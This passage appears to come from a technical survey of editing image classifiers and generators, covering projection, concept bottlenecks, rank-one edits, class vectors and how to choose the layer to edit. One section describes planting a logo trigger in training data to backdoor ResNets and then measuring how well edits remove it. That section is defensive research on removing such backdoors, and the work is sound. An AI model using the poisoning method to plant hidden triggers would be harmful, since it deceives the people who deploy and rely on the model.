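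The method assumes that every other concept is at right angles to v, which the paper calls a strong assumption, and that clean images all have nearly the same amount of v. Superposition violates both assumptions. If the amount of v in clean images varies between 1 and 3 because another feature overlaps with the tag direction, the edit sets it to 2 in every image and removes that part of the other feature.

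The method also depends on how the editor finds v. In the paper, v is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. Pahde and colleagues later found this kind of vector to be less accurate. A related method, A-ClArC, leaves the direction in the network and retrains the network instead. It adds the cue to images of other classes, or the cue's direction to their activations, so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

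### An agent that stops seeing buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, used projection to test their understanding of a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to a coin at the end of a level while avoiding obstacles such as buzzsaws and moving enemies. The network has five convolutional layers and failed about one level in 200.

They worked on the third layer, which has 32 channels. First, they estimated how much each activation contributed to the network's prediction of success. They then applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns that have no negative entries. Each pattern was a direction in the layer, and they named it by looking at the game scenes where it was strongest. Finally, they projected one direction out of the next layer's weights and ran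 each version of the network on 10,000 levels.

| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly caused the failures that the researchers had predicted. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

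The last row shows how much of the ability remained. If the edit had left the network unable to detect buzzsaws, the edited network should have failed about as often as the original did when the buzzsaws were invisible. Failures rose only 39% as much. Repeating the procedure raised this figure to about 50%, but the researchers could not raise it further without harming other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

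This experiment is good evidence that editing by projection works, but weaker evidence that directions are better than channels. Hilton and colleagues note that each direction they found was almost a single channel, so the edit was close to deleting that channel's input to the next layer. The network's design may have helped, because they had chosen five convolutional layers instead of twelve, which concentrated object features in one layer.

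The number of training levels also affected how many features were interpretable. The two researchers who rated the features judged 4% to 53% of them interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels, and 70% to 96% in networks trained on 100,000. They describe these ratings as subjective and noisy. A network that has memorised a few levels may not contain a clear "buzzsaw" direction for an editor to remove.

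### Building the concepts in

Another approach gives the network a layer whose channels have names from the start. In a concept bottleneck model, each channel in the layer before the class scores represents one concept, such as "a red head", and the class scores are weighted sums of these concepts. An editor who disagrees with a judgement can change the relevant weight directly.

The original concept bottleneck models needed labelled examples of every concept. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) added the concept layer to a finished network without such labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to list features of each class, and CLIP to score how well each feature matched each training image. They then learned combinations of the network's existing channels that followed these scores, and discarded concepts whose scores no combination followed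 closely enough. Each named concept is therefore a direction in the original network, chosen to agree with CLIP's scores.

One ImageNet model used 4,505 concepts on top of a ResNet-50. The model's final layer used only 25 to 35 concepts per class, so that a person could read the weights. Its accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for a version with an equally sparse final layer but no named concepts.

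To edit the model, they looked for images where the active concepts were right but the answer was wrong. In one case, the model had labelled a grasshopper as a cricket. They increased the weight from "a green color" to "grasshopper" and reduced its weight to "cricket" by the same amount. Five such edits, which changed ten weights out of 4.5 million, corrected 38 answers on the validation images and made 17 others wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. On the 500 images of the ten classes involved, it rose by 4.2 percentage points. They had kept edits that helped on validation images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

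These edits can correct only the last step. In another picture, the model detected "a hat" where there was none and answered "poke bonnet". Setting the "hat" activation to zero corrected the answer to "strainer", but only for that picture. The false detection came from the layers below the named concepts, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe those layers as mostly a black box.

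## Rewriting the weights of one layer

Correcting the false "hat" detection in every picture would require changing the weights that produce it. Projecting a direction out of a layer's weights can only delete a feature, but making a network treat a snowy road as a road requires replacing one feature with another. Rank-one editing makes such a replacement by changing the weights of a single layer.

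### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) developed the method for networks that generate images. They treat a convolutional layer as a memory. A key is the activation vector that enters the layer at one image position, and its value is the vector that the layer returns. If W is the layer's weight matrix, the value for key k is Wk.

This kind of memory corresponds to Kohonen's correlation matrix memories of 1972, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes. It stores a pair by adding the outer product vkᵀ to the matrix. The entry of vkᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number in v times the j-th number in k. Storing the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), and (0, 2) under (0, 1), gives

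$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by the key (1, 0) gives the value (3, 1), and multiplying it by the key (0, 1) gives (0, 2). Both values are exact because the keys have length 1 and are at right angles. A layer with n input channels can have at most n such keys, but a trained network processes far more keys than that, so changing the value of one key also changes the values of others.

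Filters that cover several positions fit the same description. Bau and colleagues give the example of a layer with 3 × 3 filters that takes in 512 channels and returns 256. The key is the 512 activations at one position. The value is the 2,304 numbers that this position contributes to the 3 × 3 patch of outputs around it. The layer adds up the overlapping patches from all positions, which gives the same output as the usual description of a convolution.

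### Deriving the edit

Suppose an editor wants the key k\* to return a new value v\*, while the values of all other keys change as little as possible. If W' is the new matrix, the value of another key kᵢ changes by (W' − W)kᵢ. The editor therefore has to solve

$$\min_{W'} \sum_i \|(W' - W)k_i\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k^* = v^*$$

Bau and colleagues start from the error in the stored values instead, which gives the same answer if W was already the best least-squares fit to those values.

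We can solve the problem one row at a time. Let δ be one row of the change W' − W, and let r be the matching entry of v\* − Wk\*, the change that the editor wants. The row's share of the sum is

$$\sum_i (\delta \cdot k_i)^2 = \delta^T C\,\delta, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$$

where C sums the outer products of the other keys. The constraint is δ · k\* = r. At the minimum, the gradient of δᵀCδ, which is 2Cδ, must be a multiple of k\*. So δ is a multiple of C⁻¹k\*. This holds for every row, and only the multiples differ. Collecting them in a column vector Λ gives

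$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The change is the product of one column and one row, which is why it is called a "rank-one edit". The row depends only on the keys, so the new value affects only the column, Λ.

Projecting a direction v out of the weights, as Hilton and colleagues did with buzzsaws, is a special case in which the key is v, the new value is zero, and the editor ignores C.

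### A two-channel example

Suppose a layer has two input channels and two output channels, and W is the identity matrix, so the layer maps every key to itself. The reference data contain the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The editor wants the layer to map the key (1, 1) to (1, 0) instead.

1. The direction C⁻¹k\* is (1/4, 1/1) = (0.25, 1).
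2. Its dot product with k\* is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.
3. The wanted change v\* − Wk\* is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1).
4. Dividing by 1.25 gives Λ = (0, −0.8).

Adding the outer product of Λ and (0.25, 1) to the identity gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now returns (1, −0.2 + 0.2) = (1, 0), as intended. If the editor had ignored C, the direction would have been (1, 1) and the second row of the new matrix would have been (−0.5, 0.5), which also meets the request.

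| Key | Value before | Value after the edit | Disturbance | Disturbance if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), seen four times | (1, 0) | (1, −0.2) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), seen once | (0, 1) | (0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Using C lowers the total squared disturbance over the five keys from 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 to 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8. It does this by moving most of the disturbance onto the rare key, which loses four-fifths of its value.

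The edit therefore disturbs rare associations more than common ones. C protects a key according to how often it occurs and how strong its activations are, regardless of how much the editor cares about it. An editor who knows which rare images matter could count them more heavily. Counting the rare key four times in the example would make the two disturbances equal at 0.5.

### What changes in a real convolutional layer

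In practice a concept such as a snowy road covers many positions, each with a slightly different key. Santurkar and colleagues, who brought the method from generators to classifiers, start with the paired images of an ordinary and a snowy road. They take the keys from the snowy image, just before the layer, and the wanted values from the original image, just after it. They then solve

$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \|v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W')\| \quad\text{with}\quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^T$$

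where S is the set of positions, f is the whole layer and d is the top eigenvector of the keys, the single direction that best represents them all. One rank-one change can't give every position exactly the value it should have, so the formula looks for the best compromise. They calculated C from the keys of the entire test set.

The layer f also includes batch normalisation and a ReLU. A formula could allow for batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The ReLU is the obstacle, because an output of zero could have come from any input of zero or below. In the two-channel example, a ReLU after the edit would turn (1, −0.2) into (1, 0), which removes the disturbance to the common key, but the rare key would still lose 0.8.

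Both groups therefore keep the direction from the linear case and search for Λ numerically. Santurkar and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 80,000 steps of gradient-based optimisation, and an edit took just over a minute. The direction is no longer guaranteed to be the least disruptive, because it was derived for a linear layer.

In a residual network, setting a block's contribution to 0 doesn't remove the signal carried by the skip connection. Suppose a channel holds 2 for snow and 0 for a road before a block, and the block adds 1 for snow and 0 for a road. Changing the block's contribution for snow to 0 lowers the total only from 3 to 2. Santurkar and colleagues avoid this by editing only the last convolution in a block and counting the skip connection as part of the layer's output. The target for snow is then a total of 0, the same as for a road, which the block can reach by contributing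 −2.

### First results on image generators

Bau and colleagues built an interface that lets a user copy an object from one generated picture and paste it into another. In one example, the user pasted a rider's helmet onto a horse's head, then marked the heads of other horses, from which the method computed a common direction for "horse's head". After the edit, the generator put hats on horses in many poses, although there were no horses with hats in its training pictures or earlier output.

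They compared their method with fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on the new examples. One edit replaced domes with spires on churches, and another made faces smile. To measure unwanted change, they scored how different each picture looked before and after the edit, outside the domes or mouths. A score of 0 means no difference.

| Weights that could change | Dome pixels changed correctly | Unwanted change to churches | Smiling faces | Unwanted change to faces |
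|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted directions | 92.0% | 0.02 | 84.4% | 0.04 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.7% | 0.29 | 90.9% | 0.30 |
| All layers | 41.2% | 0.36 | 85.8% | 0.40 |

Before the edit, 78.4% of the faces were smiling, so the restricted edit raised that share by only 6 percentage points, half as much as unrestricted training of the same layer. But it was clearly better at leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. The spire edit used ten directions, so it was not rank-one. A rank-one edit that turned domes into trees changed about 49% of the dome pixels correctly, compared with 10% for fine-tuning all layers.

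Bau and colleagues compared the edit with switching off channels by using each to remove watermarks. The church generator sometimes produced text like that on stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 channels most closely correlated with the text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Switching off 60 left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the visible watermarks with few other changes. Its target was one picture from which switching off 30 channels had removed the text. The edit therefore generalised better than the ablation used to produce its target, which suggests that the watermark lay along a direction that no small set of channels matched.

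The researchers also changed the relationship between windows and reflections. A generator of kitchen images added reflections to tabletops when a window was present. Using 15 pairs of scenes with and without windows, they found a rank-one change to one layer that reversed this, so that adding a window dimmed the reflections. They show this in example pictures but do not measure how often it works.

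### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

Santurkar and colleagues first tried the method on the snowy police van described earlier. They used this one pair of images to edit the last convolutional layer of a VGG16, then tested the network on their real photographs of seven other classes in snow. Errors fell consistently across several of these classes. The edit works on activations and uses no class labels, so it doesn't specify the type of vehicle.

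Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on the 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images that contained snow, to check whether it harmed other snowy images, such as skiing pictures. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. They conclude that the edit did not disproportionately affect images with snow. The small drop supports this for snowy images overall, but an average over 246 images can't rule out damage to a class with only a few of them.

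Their second test was the "iPod" error in a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They edited the last layer they considered for this network so that the written word produced the same activations as a blank patch. One version of the edit used a photograph of a teapot with handwriting on it, and another used a picture of a can opener with typed text pasted in. Either version corrected every "iPod" error in the test, with little loss of accuracy on real iPods.

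This test used only six objects, including the teapot, all photographed against a plain background. The can-opener version is stronger evidence because it generalised from typed to handwritten text and from one object to six others. Neither version shows that CLIP would ignore other misleading words, because the edit concerned only "iPod".

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Santurkar and colleagues used the same altered images, with the correct class labels, to fine-tune the network in two ways. Local fine-tuning changed the weights of one layer, and global fine-tuning also changed every layer after it. In the snow test, neither improved accuracy. In the iPod test, local fine-tuning corrected some errors and global fine-tuning corrected most.

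But after global fine-tuning on the teapot, the network associated the word "iPod" with teapots and recognised fewer real iPods. This happened because a network trained to label a teapot with "iPod" written on it as "teapot" can reduce its error either by learning to ignore the word or by learning that the word means "teapot". Both solutions work equally well on that picture and differ only on pictures of other things.

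A larger comparison tested VGG and ResNet classifiers, trained on ImageNet and on a collection of scenes, using the restyled concepts from the pipeline described earlier. For each test, the researchers took three or ten pairs of example images from a single class, such as cars with ordinary and wooden wheels. They then tested the network on other images from that class and on different classes with the same concept, such as scooters with wooden wheels. Some tests used a texture that was not in the example pairs.

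| | Class used for the change | Other classes with the same concept |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit | Corrected many errors | Corrected errors, often by more than 20 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning | Corrected many errors | Usually caused more errors than it fixed |

Both methods still worked on the first class when the texture was new. They differed on the other classes, where fine-tuning often did even worse when the researchers gave it more examples or allowed a larger drop in overall accuracy. More examples from one class don't help the network separate the concept from the class, because they all have the same label. More examples generally helped the rank-one edit on every class.

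This result applies only to fine-tuning on a few images of one class, whereas fine-tuning on balanced data worked well for Waterbirds. The rank-one edit also used more information, since it relied on both images in each pair, while fine-tuning used only the altered image and its label.

To test how much the rank-one restriction contributed, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the edit without it. The layer still had to turn the altered image's keys into the original image's values, but its weights could change freely. The unrestricted edit corrected significantly fewer errors, both in the class used for the edit and in other classes. They attribute this to overfitting, because a layer with so many free weights can fit the details of a few examples instead of the concept they share. Bau and colleagues found a similar result with churches, where removing the restriction made the edit less successful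 and more disruptive.

### Why editing the whole image worked better

The original method sums only over the positions that contain the concept to be changed. For the snowy road, these would be the positions inside a hand-drawn outline, or mask, around the road. Santurkar and colleagues found that including every position in the image corrected more errors, even though using the mask might seem more precise.

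Their explanation is that including the other positions penalises changes to associations that have nothing to do with snow. Far from the road, the two images are alike, so the target values there are the ones the layer already produces.

Suppose we add a position to the two-channel example, with the rare key (0, 1) and a value that should stay the same. If we keep the direction (0.25, 1) and minimise the sum of squared errors at both positions, the second entry of Λ becomes −0.49 instead of −0.8. The disturbance to the rare key, which C did not protect, falls from 0.8 to 0.49. However, the edited key (1, 1) now gives (1, 0.39), which is only part of the way to (1, 0).

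A second possible explanation is that replacing the road also changes the keys of the vehicle above it, because each activation in a deep layer depends on a large part of the image. A mask around the road would leave those keys uncorrected. Santurkar and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

### An edited fossil detector

In *Improving Data-Efficient Fossil Segmentation via Model Editing* (2023), Panigrahi, Manzuk and colleagues applied the method to a Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines objects. They wanted to trace archaeocyathids, extinct reef-building sponges, in photographs of sliced rock. An expert needs about two hours to label one photograph, so they had only ten labelled photographs, six for training and four for evaluation. The network often mistook another kind of fossil for the sponges.

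When the researchers painted everything except the sponges the colour of red mud, the network's outlines on the training images improved from an average IoU of 0.63 to 0.78. They then edited five convolutional layers so that the original image would produce the activations of the painted one. They made a separate edit with each of the six training images and tested each one on 215 sponges in the other four photographs.

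| Network | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Edit with the best image | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of the outlined area that is sponge, and recall is the share of the sponge that lies inside the outline. Panigrahi and colleagues count the edit as an improvement because wrongly included material spoils the three-dimensional model they build from the outlines. For someone who needed complete outlines, the edited network would be worse. The edit reproduced only part of what painting the image had achieved. Some of the sponges are themselves filled with red mud, so the edited network may miss parts of them because it treats more of the image as mud. The researchers also picked the best image by its results on the evaluation photographs, so the precision of 0.91 is probably slightly too high.

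The researchers also tried to edit the network so that it would treat all sponges as porous, because it outlined sponges with a porous texture better than those filled with mud. Pasting the porous texture into the training images had raised recall on them from 0.77 to 0.87, but none of the six edits to the weights improved the network's results on new images. Panigrahi and colleagues suspect that the contrast between the sponges and the new texture was too weak. An edit to the weights may therefore fail even when the corresponding change to the picture helps.

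Several edits in a row did not add up either. A network edited with images A, B and C in turn performed the same as one edited only with C, and most other sequences also behaved much like their last edit. The two-channel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, after the first edit, the editor notices the damage to the rare key (0, 1) and makes a second edit to restore its value. The direction is now (0, 1), and the matrix becomes

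$$W'' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rare key again returns (0, 1), but the key (1, 1) returns (1, 0.8), so the repair has undone four-fifths of the first edit. The formula protects an earlier edit only if the editor adds its key to C.

An editor can also apply an edit at partial strength. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) mentions earlier work on CLIP-like models in which a weighted average of the original and edited weights let users trade performance on the old task against performance on the new one. For a rank-one edit, averaging the weights is the same as scaling Λ. Applying the first edit in the example at half strength would give (1, 0.5) for the key (1, 1) and halve both disturbances, to 0.1 and 0.4. The paper also describes the robustness of edited models to new kinds of data as previously unstudied.

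More recent work has kept the rank-one form. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* reports that a single cleaned image is enough for good results, although some layers are much easier to edit than others.

### Class vectors

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, propose an alternative that works on whole classes. It requires two versions of a network, one before and one after fine-tuning on a task. The class vector for class c is the change in the average activations for that class just before the final classification layer:

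$$\kappa_c = \bar z_c^{\,after} - \bar z_c^{\,before}$$

An editor can add a multiple of this vector, κ, to the activations during each run, but only for images whose activations are similar enough to the class average. Alternatively, the editor can train a few layers so that images of the class produce the shifted activations without this step. To make a network forget a class, Kim and Do shift its activations by −1.5κ. The class average after fine-tuning is the earlier average plus κ, so this shift moves it to the earlier average minus 0.5κ.

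They tested this on three convolutional networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each cell gives the accuracy on the forgotten digit, then on the other digits.

| Network | Vector added to activations | Vector built into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2%, 97.0% | 0.0%, 99.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.5%, 84.2% | 0.0%, 99.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.0%, 95.3% | 0.0%, 99.1% |

Building the vector into the weights worked better in every case. A common alternative, training the network to get the class wrong, reduced the third network's accuracy on the other digits to about 11%. But forgetting one digit is an easy test, because digits share little background and the classes are well separated. Kim and Do acknowledge that their method assumes this separation and may not work when labels are noisy, some classes are rare or images within a class vary greatly.

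Class arithmetic can also target a concept. Subtracting the class vector for ordinary fire trucks from the one for fire trucks in snow leaves a vector for snow. This resembles the difference of averages that Pahde and colleagues tested and has the same weakness if the two groups of pictures differ in other ways.

Kim and Do tried this on the snow photographs that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, but only with vision transformers. In the model that improved least of the three, building the class vector into the weights raised average accuracy from 55.2% to 72.7%. A baseline they credit to Santurkar and colleagues reached 72.0%. On the other two models, class vectors beat the baseline by 2.3 and 3.7 percentage points. These leads are small, given that accuracy varied by about 20 points between classes. The baseline trained part of the transformer's last block to match the activations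 of clean images, so the comparison is weak evidence about rank-one edits in a convolutional network.

Kim and Do also prove that infinitely many weight changes can produce the same shift in activations if the edit is small and the network has many more weights than the vector has entries.

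## Choosing which layer to change

A rank-one edit changes one layer, so the editor first has to choose which one. Editors can try several layers and keep the best, restore clean activations one layer at a time to see which layers matter, or calculate a score for each layer in advance.

### Trying several layers

Santurkar and colleagues tuned the choice of layer along with other settings, such as the learning rate. They tried four layers of each VGG network and three of each ResNet, leaving out the early layers, which had done worse in their first experiments. For each combination of concept and texture, such as wooden wheels, they set aside 30% of the restyled images. They picked the settings that corrected the most errors on these images without lowering accuracy by more than their limit of 0.25%, then measured the result on the other 70%. If no settings met this limit, they left the network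 unedited.

In a direct comparison on VGG16, edits to deeper layers corrected more errors, both in the class used for the edit and in other classes. Fine-tuning a single layer also helped the class used for the edit more in deeper layers, and most in the second-to-last layer, but fine-tuning deeper layers seemed to do more harm to the other classes. The best layer can therefore depend on the editing method as well as the network.

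Trials measure exactly what the editor wants, and each edit takes little more than a minute. However, trials need validation images that show the concept in several classes. Santurkar and colleagues had too few photographs for this in the snow and "iPod" tests, so they chose the last layer based on its results with restyled images.

### Restoring clean activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another, as Mini and colleagues did between mazes. When the two runs use a clean and a corrupted version of the same input, researchers often call it causal tracing. It takes three runs:

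1. Run the network on the clean input and store the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record how far the score of the correct answer falls.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace the activations of one part with the stored ones, and record how far the score recovers.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* expresses the recovery as a fraction of the loss:

$$\frac{p_{restored} - p_{corrupted}}{p_{clean} - p_{corrupted}}$$

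where p is the probability of the correct answer in each run.

Consider a residual network with two blocks and one channel, which holds the evidence for "truck". The channel starts at 1. Block 1 adds 2 if the truck is on an ordinary road and nothing if the road is snowy. Block 2 adds half of whatever it receives. The ordinary picture ends with 1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5, and the snowy one with 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. If we measure recovery on this evidence instead of a probability, the results are as follows:

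| Restored in the snowy run | Final evidence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 0% |
| What block 1 adds | 4.5 | 100% |
| What block 2 adds | 2.5 | 33% |
| The whole channel after block 1 | 4.5 | 100% |
| The whole channel after block 2 | 4.5 | 100% |

The last row would be 100% whatever block 2 did. The rest of a network receives the image only through the activations that a layer passes on, so if we restore all of those activations, it gets the same input as in the clean run and must give the same answer. Restoring everything in a late layer therefore doesn't show where the network stores the answer. In a network without skip connections, such as VGG16, the same is true of every layer.

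An informative test restores only some channels, some positions or one block's contribution. Even then, the results are biased towards later parts of the network, because their outputs depend on earlier ones. Restoring block 2's contribution recovers a third of the loss, although block 2 applies the same rule to both pictures and the fault is entirely in block 1.

### Scoring layers by attribution

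*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* describes a way to choose the layer by calculation. It needs a corrupted image and its clean pair, for example a photograph with and without a logo that misleads the network. The method then repeats these steps:

1. For each layer, divide the gap between the two outputs among the layer's features.
2. Weight the result by the direction of the rank-one edit in that layer, and use its overall size as the layer's score.
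3. Edit the layer with the highest score, so that the activations from the corrupted image return the values from the clean one.
4. Measure the remaining gap and the loss of overall accuracy. If the loss exceeds a fixed budget, discard this edit and stop. If the gap is small enough, keep the edit and stop. Otherwise start again with the edited network.

The chosen layer can differ in the second round because the first edit has changed the scores. The maximum allowed loss of accuracy was 3% for planted triggers, 7% for spurious cues and 5% for skin lesions.

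For feature i in layer l, the attribution in step 1 is

$$M_i^l = \big(f_l(x)_i - f_l(\tilde x)_i\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\hat x)}{\partial f_l(\hat x)_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \hat x = \tilde x + \alpha(x - \tilde x)$$

where x is the clean image and x̃ the corrupted one. The first factor is the change in the feature between the two images. The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to that feature as the corrupted image gradually turns into the clean one. The score in step 2 is the norm (the length, taken over all entries) of M^l(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C⁻¹k\* is the row that the rank-one edit uses.

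### Do the attributions add up?

The paper justifies comparing layers by the lemma that the attributions in every layer add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃). The lemma holds for the pixels, because each pixel changes at a constant rate along the path from one image to the other. A feature inside the network generally doesn't change at a constant rate, because of the ReLUs before it.

Suppose an input x rises from 0 in the corrupted image to 2 in the clean one. A hidden feature is h = ReLU(x − 1), and the output is ReLU(h − 0.5). The feature rises from 0 to 1 and the output from 0 to 0.5. The output responds only in the last quarter of the path, when h is above 0.5, so its average sensitivity to the feature is 0.25. The attribution of the hidden feature is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, half of the true change. The attribution of the input is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is correct. The proof is wrong because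 it treats the product of total change and average sensitivity as equal to an integral along the feature's own path.

Skip connections cause a second problem. If a block computes y = 2x + x and x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises by 3, but only 2 of that passes through the block's own layers. The layers' attributions can't add up to the full change unless the researcher measures the features after the skip connection is added. The lemma does hold for the last features before the class scores, because each score is a weighted sum of them, so the sensitivity is constant.

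Equal totals would not make the scores comparable anyway, because the score depends on length rather than on the sum. Attributions of 3 and 0 have a length of 3, whereas 10 and −7 also add up to 3 but have a length of 12.2. The weighting in step 2 has a similar flaw. The norm of a column times a row is the product of their lengths, so it makes no difference which way the edit direction points. Doubling the activations that enter a layer and halving the layer's weights would leave every answer unchanged, but it would halve the layer's score. (The paper's supplement describes another weighting, by C^(−1/2), and it is unclear which one produced the results.)

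The researchers also estimate the integral from only two images, the one halfway along the path and the clean one. In the example above, this gives the input an attribution of 1 instead of 0.5. The score is therefore a rule of thumb, justified by how well it works.

### How much the choice of layer added

The main test used ResNet-18s with a planted trigger. The researchers blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into 1% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 0.1% for ImageNet, and labelled those images as one target class. The attack success rate is the share of images with the logo that the trained network assigns to that class.

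| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 89.97% | 6.21% | 65.42% | 8.09% |
| Edit to the last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
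| Edits to chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Edits to chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

With one clean image, editing the last layer lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 by 97.4 percentage points, and choosing which layer to edit lowered it by another 1.2. On ImageNet, choosing the layer lowered attack success by a further 1.4 points but also lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The choice mattered more with a second logo, where attack success on ImageNet was 15.24% after editing the last layer and 6.15% after editing chosen layers.

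These comparisons don't isolate the value of the score, because the method that chooses its layers can also edit more than one. Repeated edits to randomly chosen layers might have achieved part of the gain. The fine-tuning baseline retrained only the last convolutional layer, so the table doesn't show how well broader retraining would have done.

In another test, the researchers added the logo to half of the CIFAR-10 training images of one class and left the labels correct. The resulting network recognised 94.42% of that class without the logo and 100% with it. One-image edits reduced this gap from 5.58 points to 2.23 in the last layer and to 1.86 in chosen layers. P-ClArC, which sets the amount of a feature to its average in clean images, reduced the gap to 0.23 points, but the network then recognised only 16.89% of the images without the logo and 17.12% with it. On ImageNet, the corresponding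 figures for P-ClArC were 8.32% and 10.91%. The direction it removed may overlap with other features of the class, although poor tuning could also explain the result. A small gap is a good sign only if accuracy on the clean images stays high.

The skin-lesion test used a natural cue, the coloured patches that accompany some benign lesions. The researchers made clean versions of the images by hand, covering each patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The network they edited was an EfficientNet-B4.

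| Repair | Clean images used | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Edit to the last layer | 10 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| Edits to chosen layers | 10 | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The lower accuracy on pictures with patches is intended, since the network had been getting many of them right only because of the patch. Overall accuracy stayed between 79% and 80.5%.

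The method worked less well on Waterbirds. Editing the last layer of a ResNet-34 raised worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 66.84%, and editing chosen layers raised it to 69.18%. Shah and colleagues had gained 19 points by removing filters from a ResNet-50. The networks and images differed, but the gap suggests that this method handles a varied natural background less well than a logo.

To test the score, the researchers edited each candidate layer separately and checked whether the highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit.

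| Network | Number of networks | Layers to choose from | First choice was the best | Best layer was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% |

By the paper's description, this means four of five, four of five and one of two, or nine of 12 in total. Random guesses would have been right about once, so the score is informative. But 12 networks is a small sample. With four successes out of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to 99%. The test also doesn't compare the score with a simple rule such as "always edit the last layer", though such a rule would sometimes be wrong because the best layer differed between datasets and kinds of error. With only eight candidate layers, an editor who has validation images could also try them all.

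### When tracing does not predict editing

A score that predicts where an edit will work does not necessarily show where the network stores a judgement. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew, such as which country a university is in. For each fact, the researchers corrupted the subject's name with noise and restored the activations in groups of five neighbouring layers. Separately, they used ROME, a rank-one edit, to replace the fact with a false one, trying the edit at nine of the model's 28 layers.

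Facts with a stronger trace at layer 6 were slightly harder to rewrite there, with a correlation of −0.13. They should have been easier to rewrite if edits worked best where the model stored the fact. In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

In the wider tests, across several editing methods and goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most the 3.2 percentage points mentioned earlier. These results answer the objection that tracing had little left to explain in the narrower test. The average success score there was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% may reflect failures in the last layer.

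Tracing did best when the researchers matched the edit to it, by keeping the noise in the input and editing the model to give the true answer anyway. Tracing then explained an additional 3% of the variation, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. This variant is also the most similar to correcting a network's judgement of an image with a logo, because both edits make a corrupted input produce the clean answer. So even the closest equivalent in language models gives little support for tracing first and editing where the trace is strongest.

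The researchers suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. In the truck example, the error arises in block 1, but we could edit block 2 to add 3.5 whenever it receives 1. The snowy truck would then end with 4.5, the same as on an ordinary road. But any other picture that reaches block 2 with a value of 1 would get the same increase.

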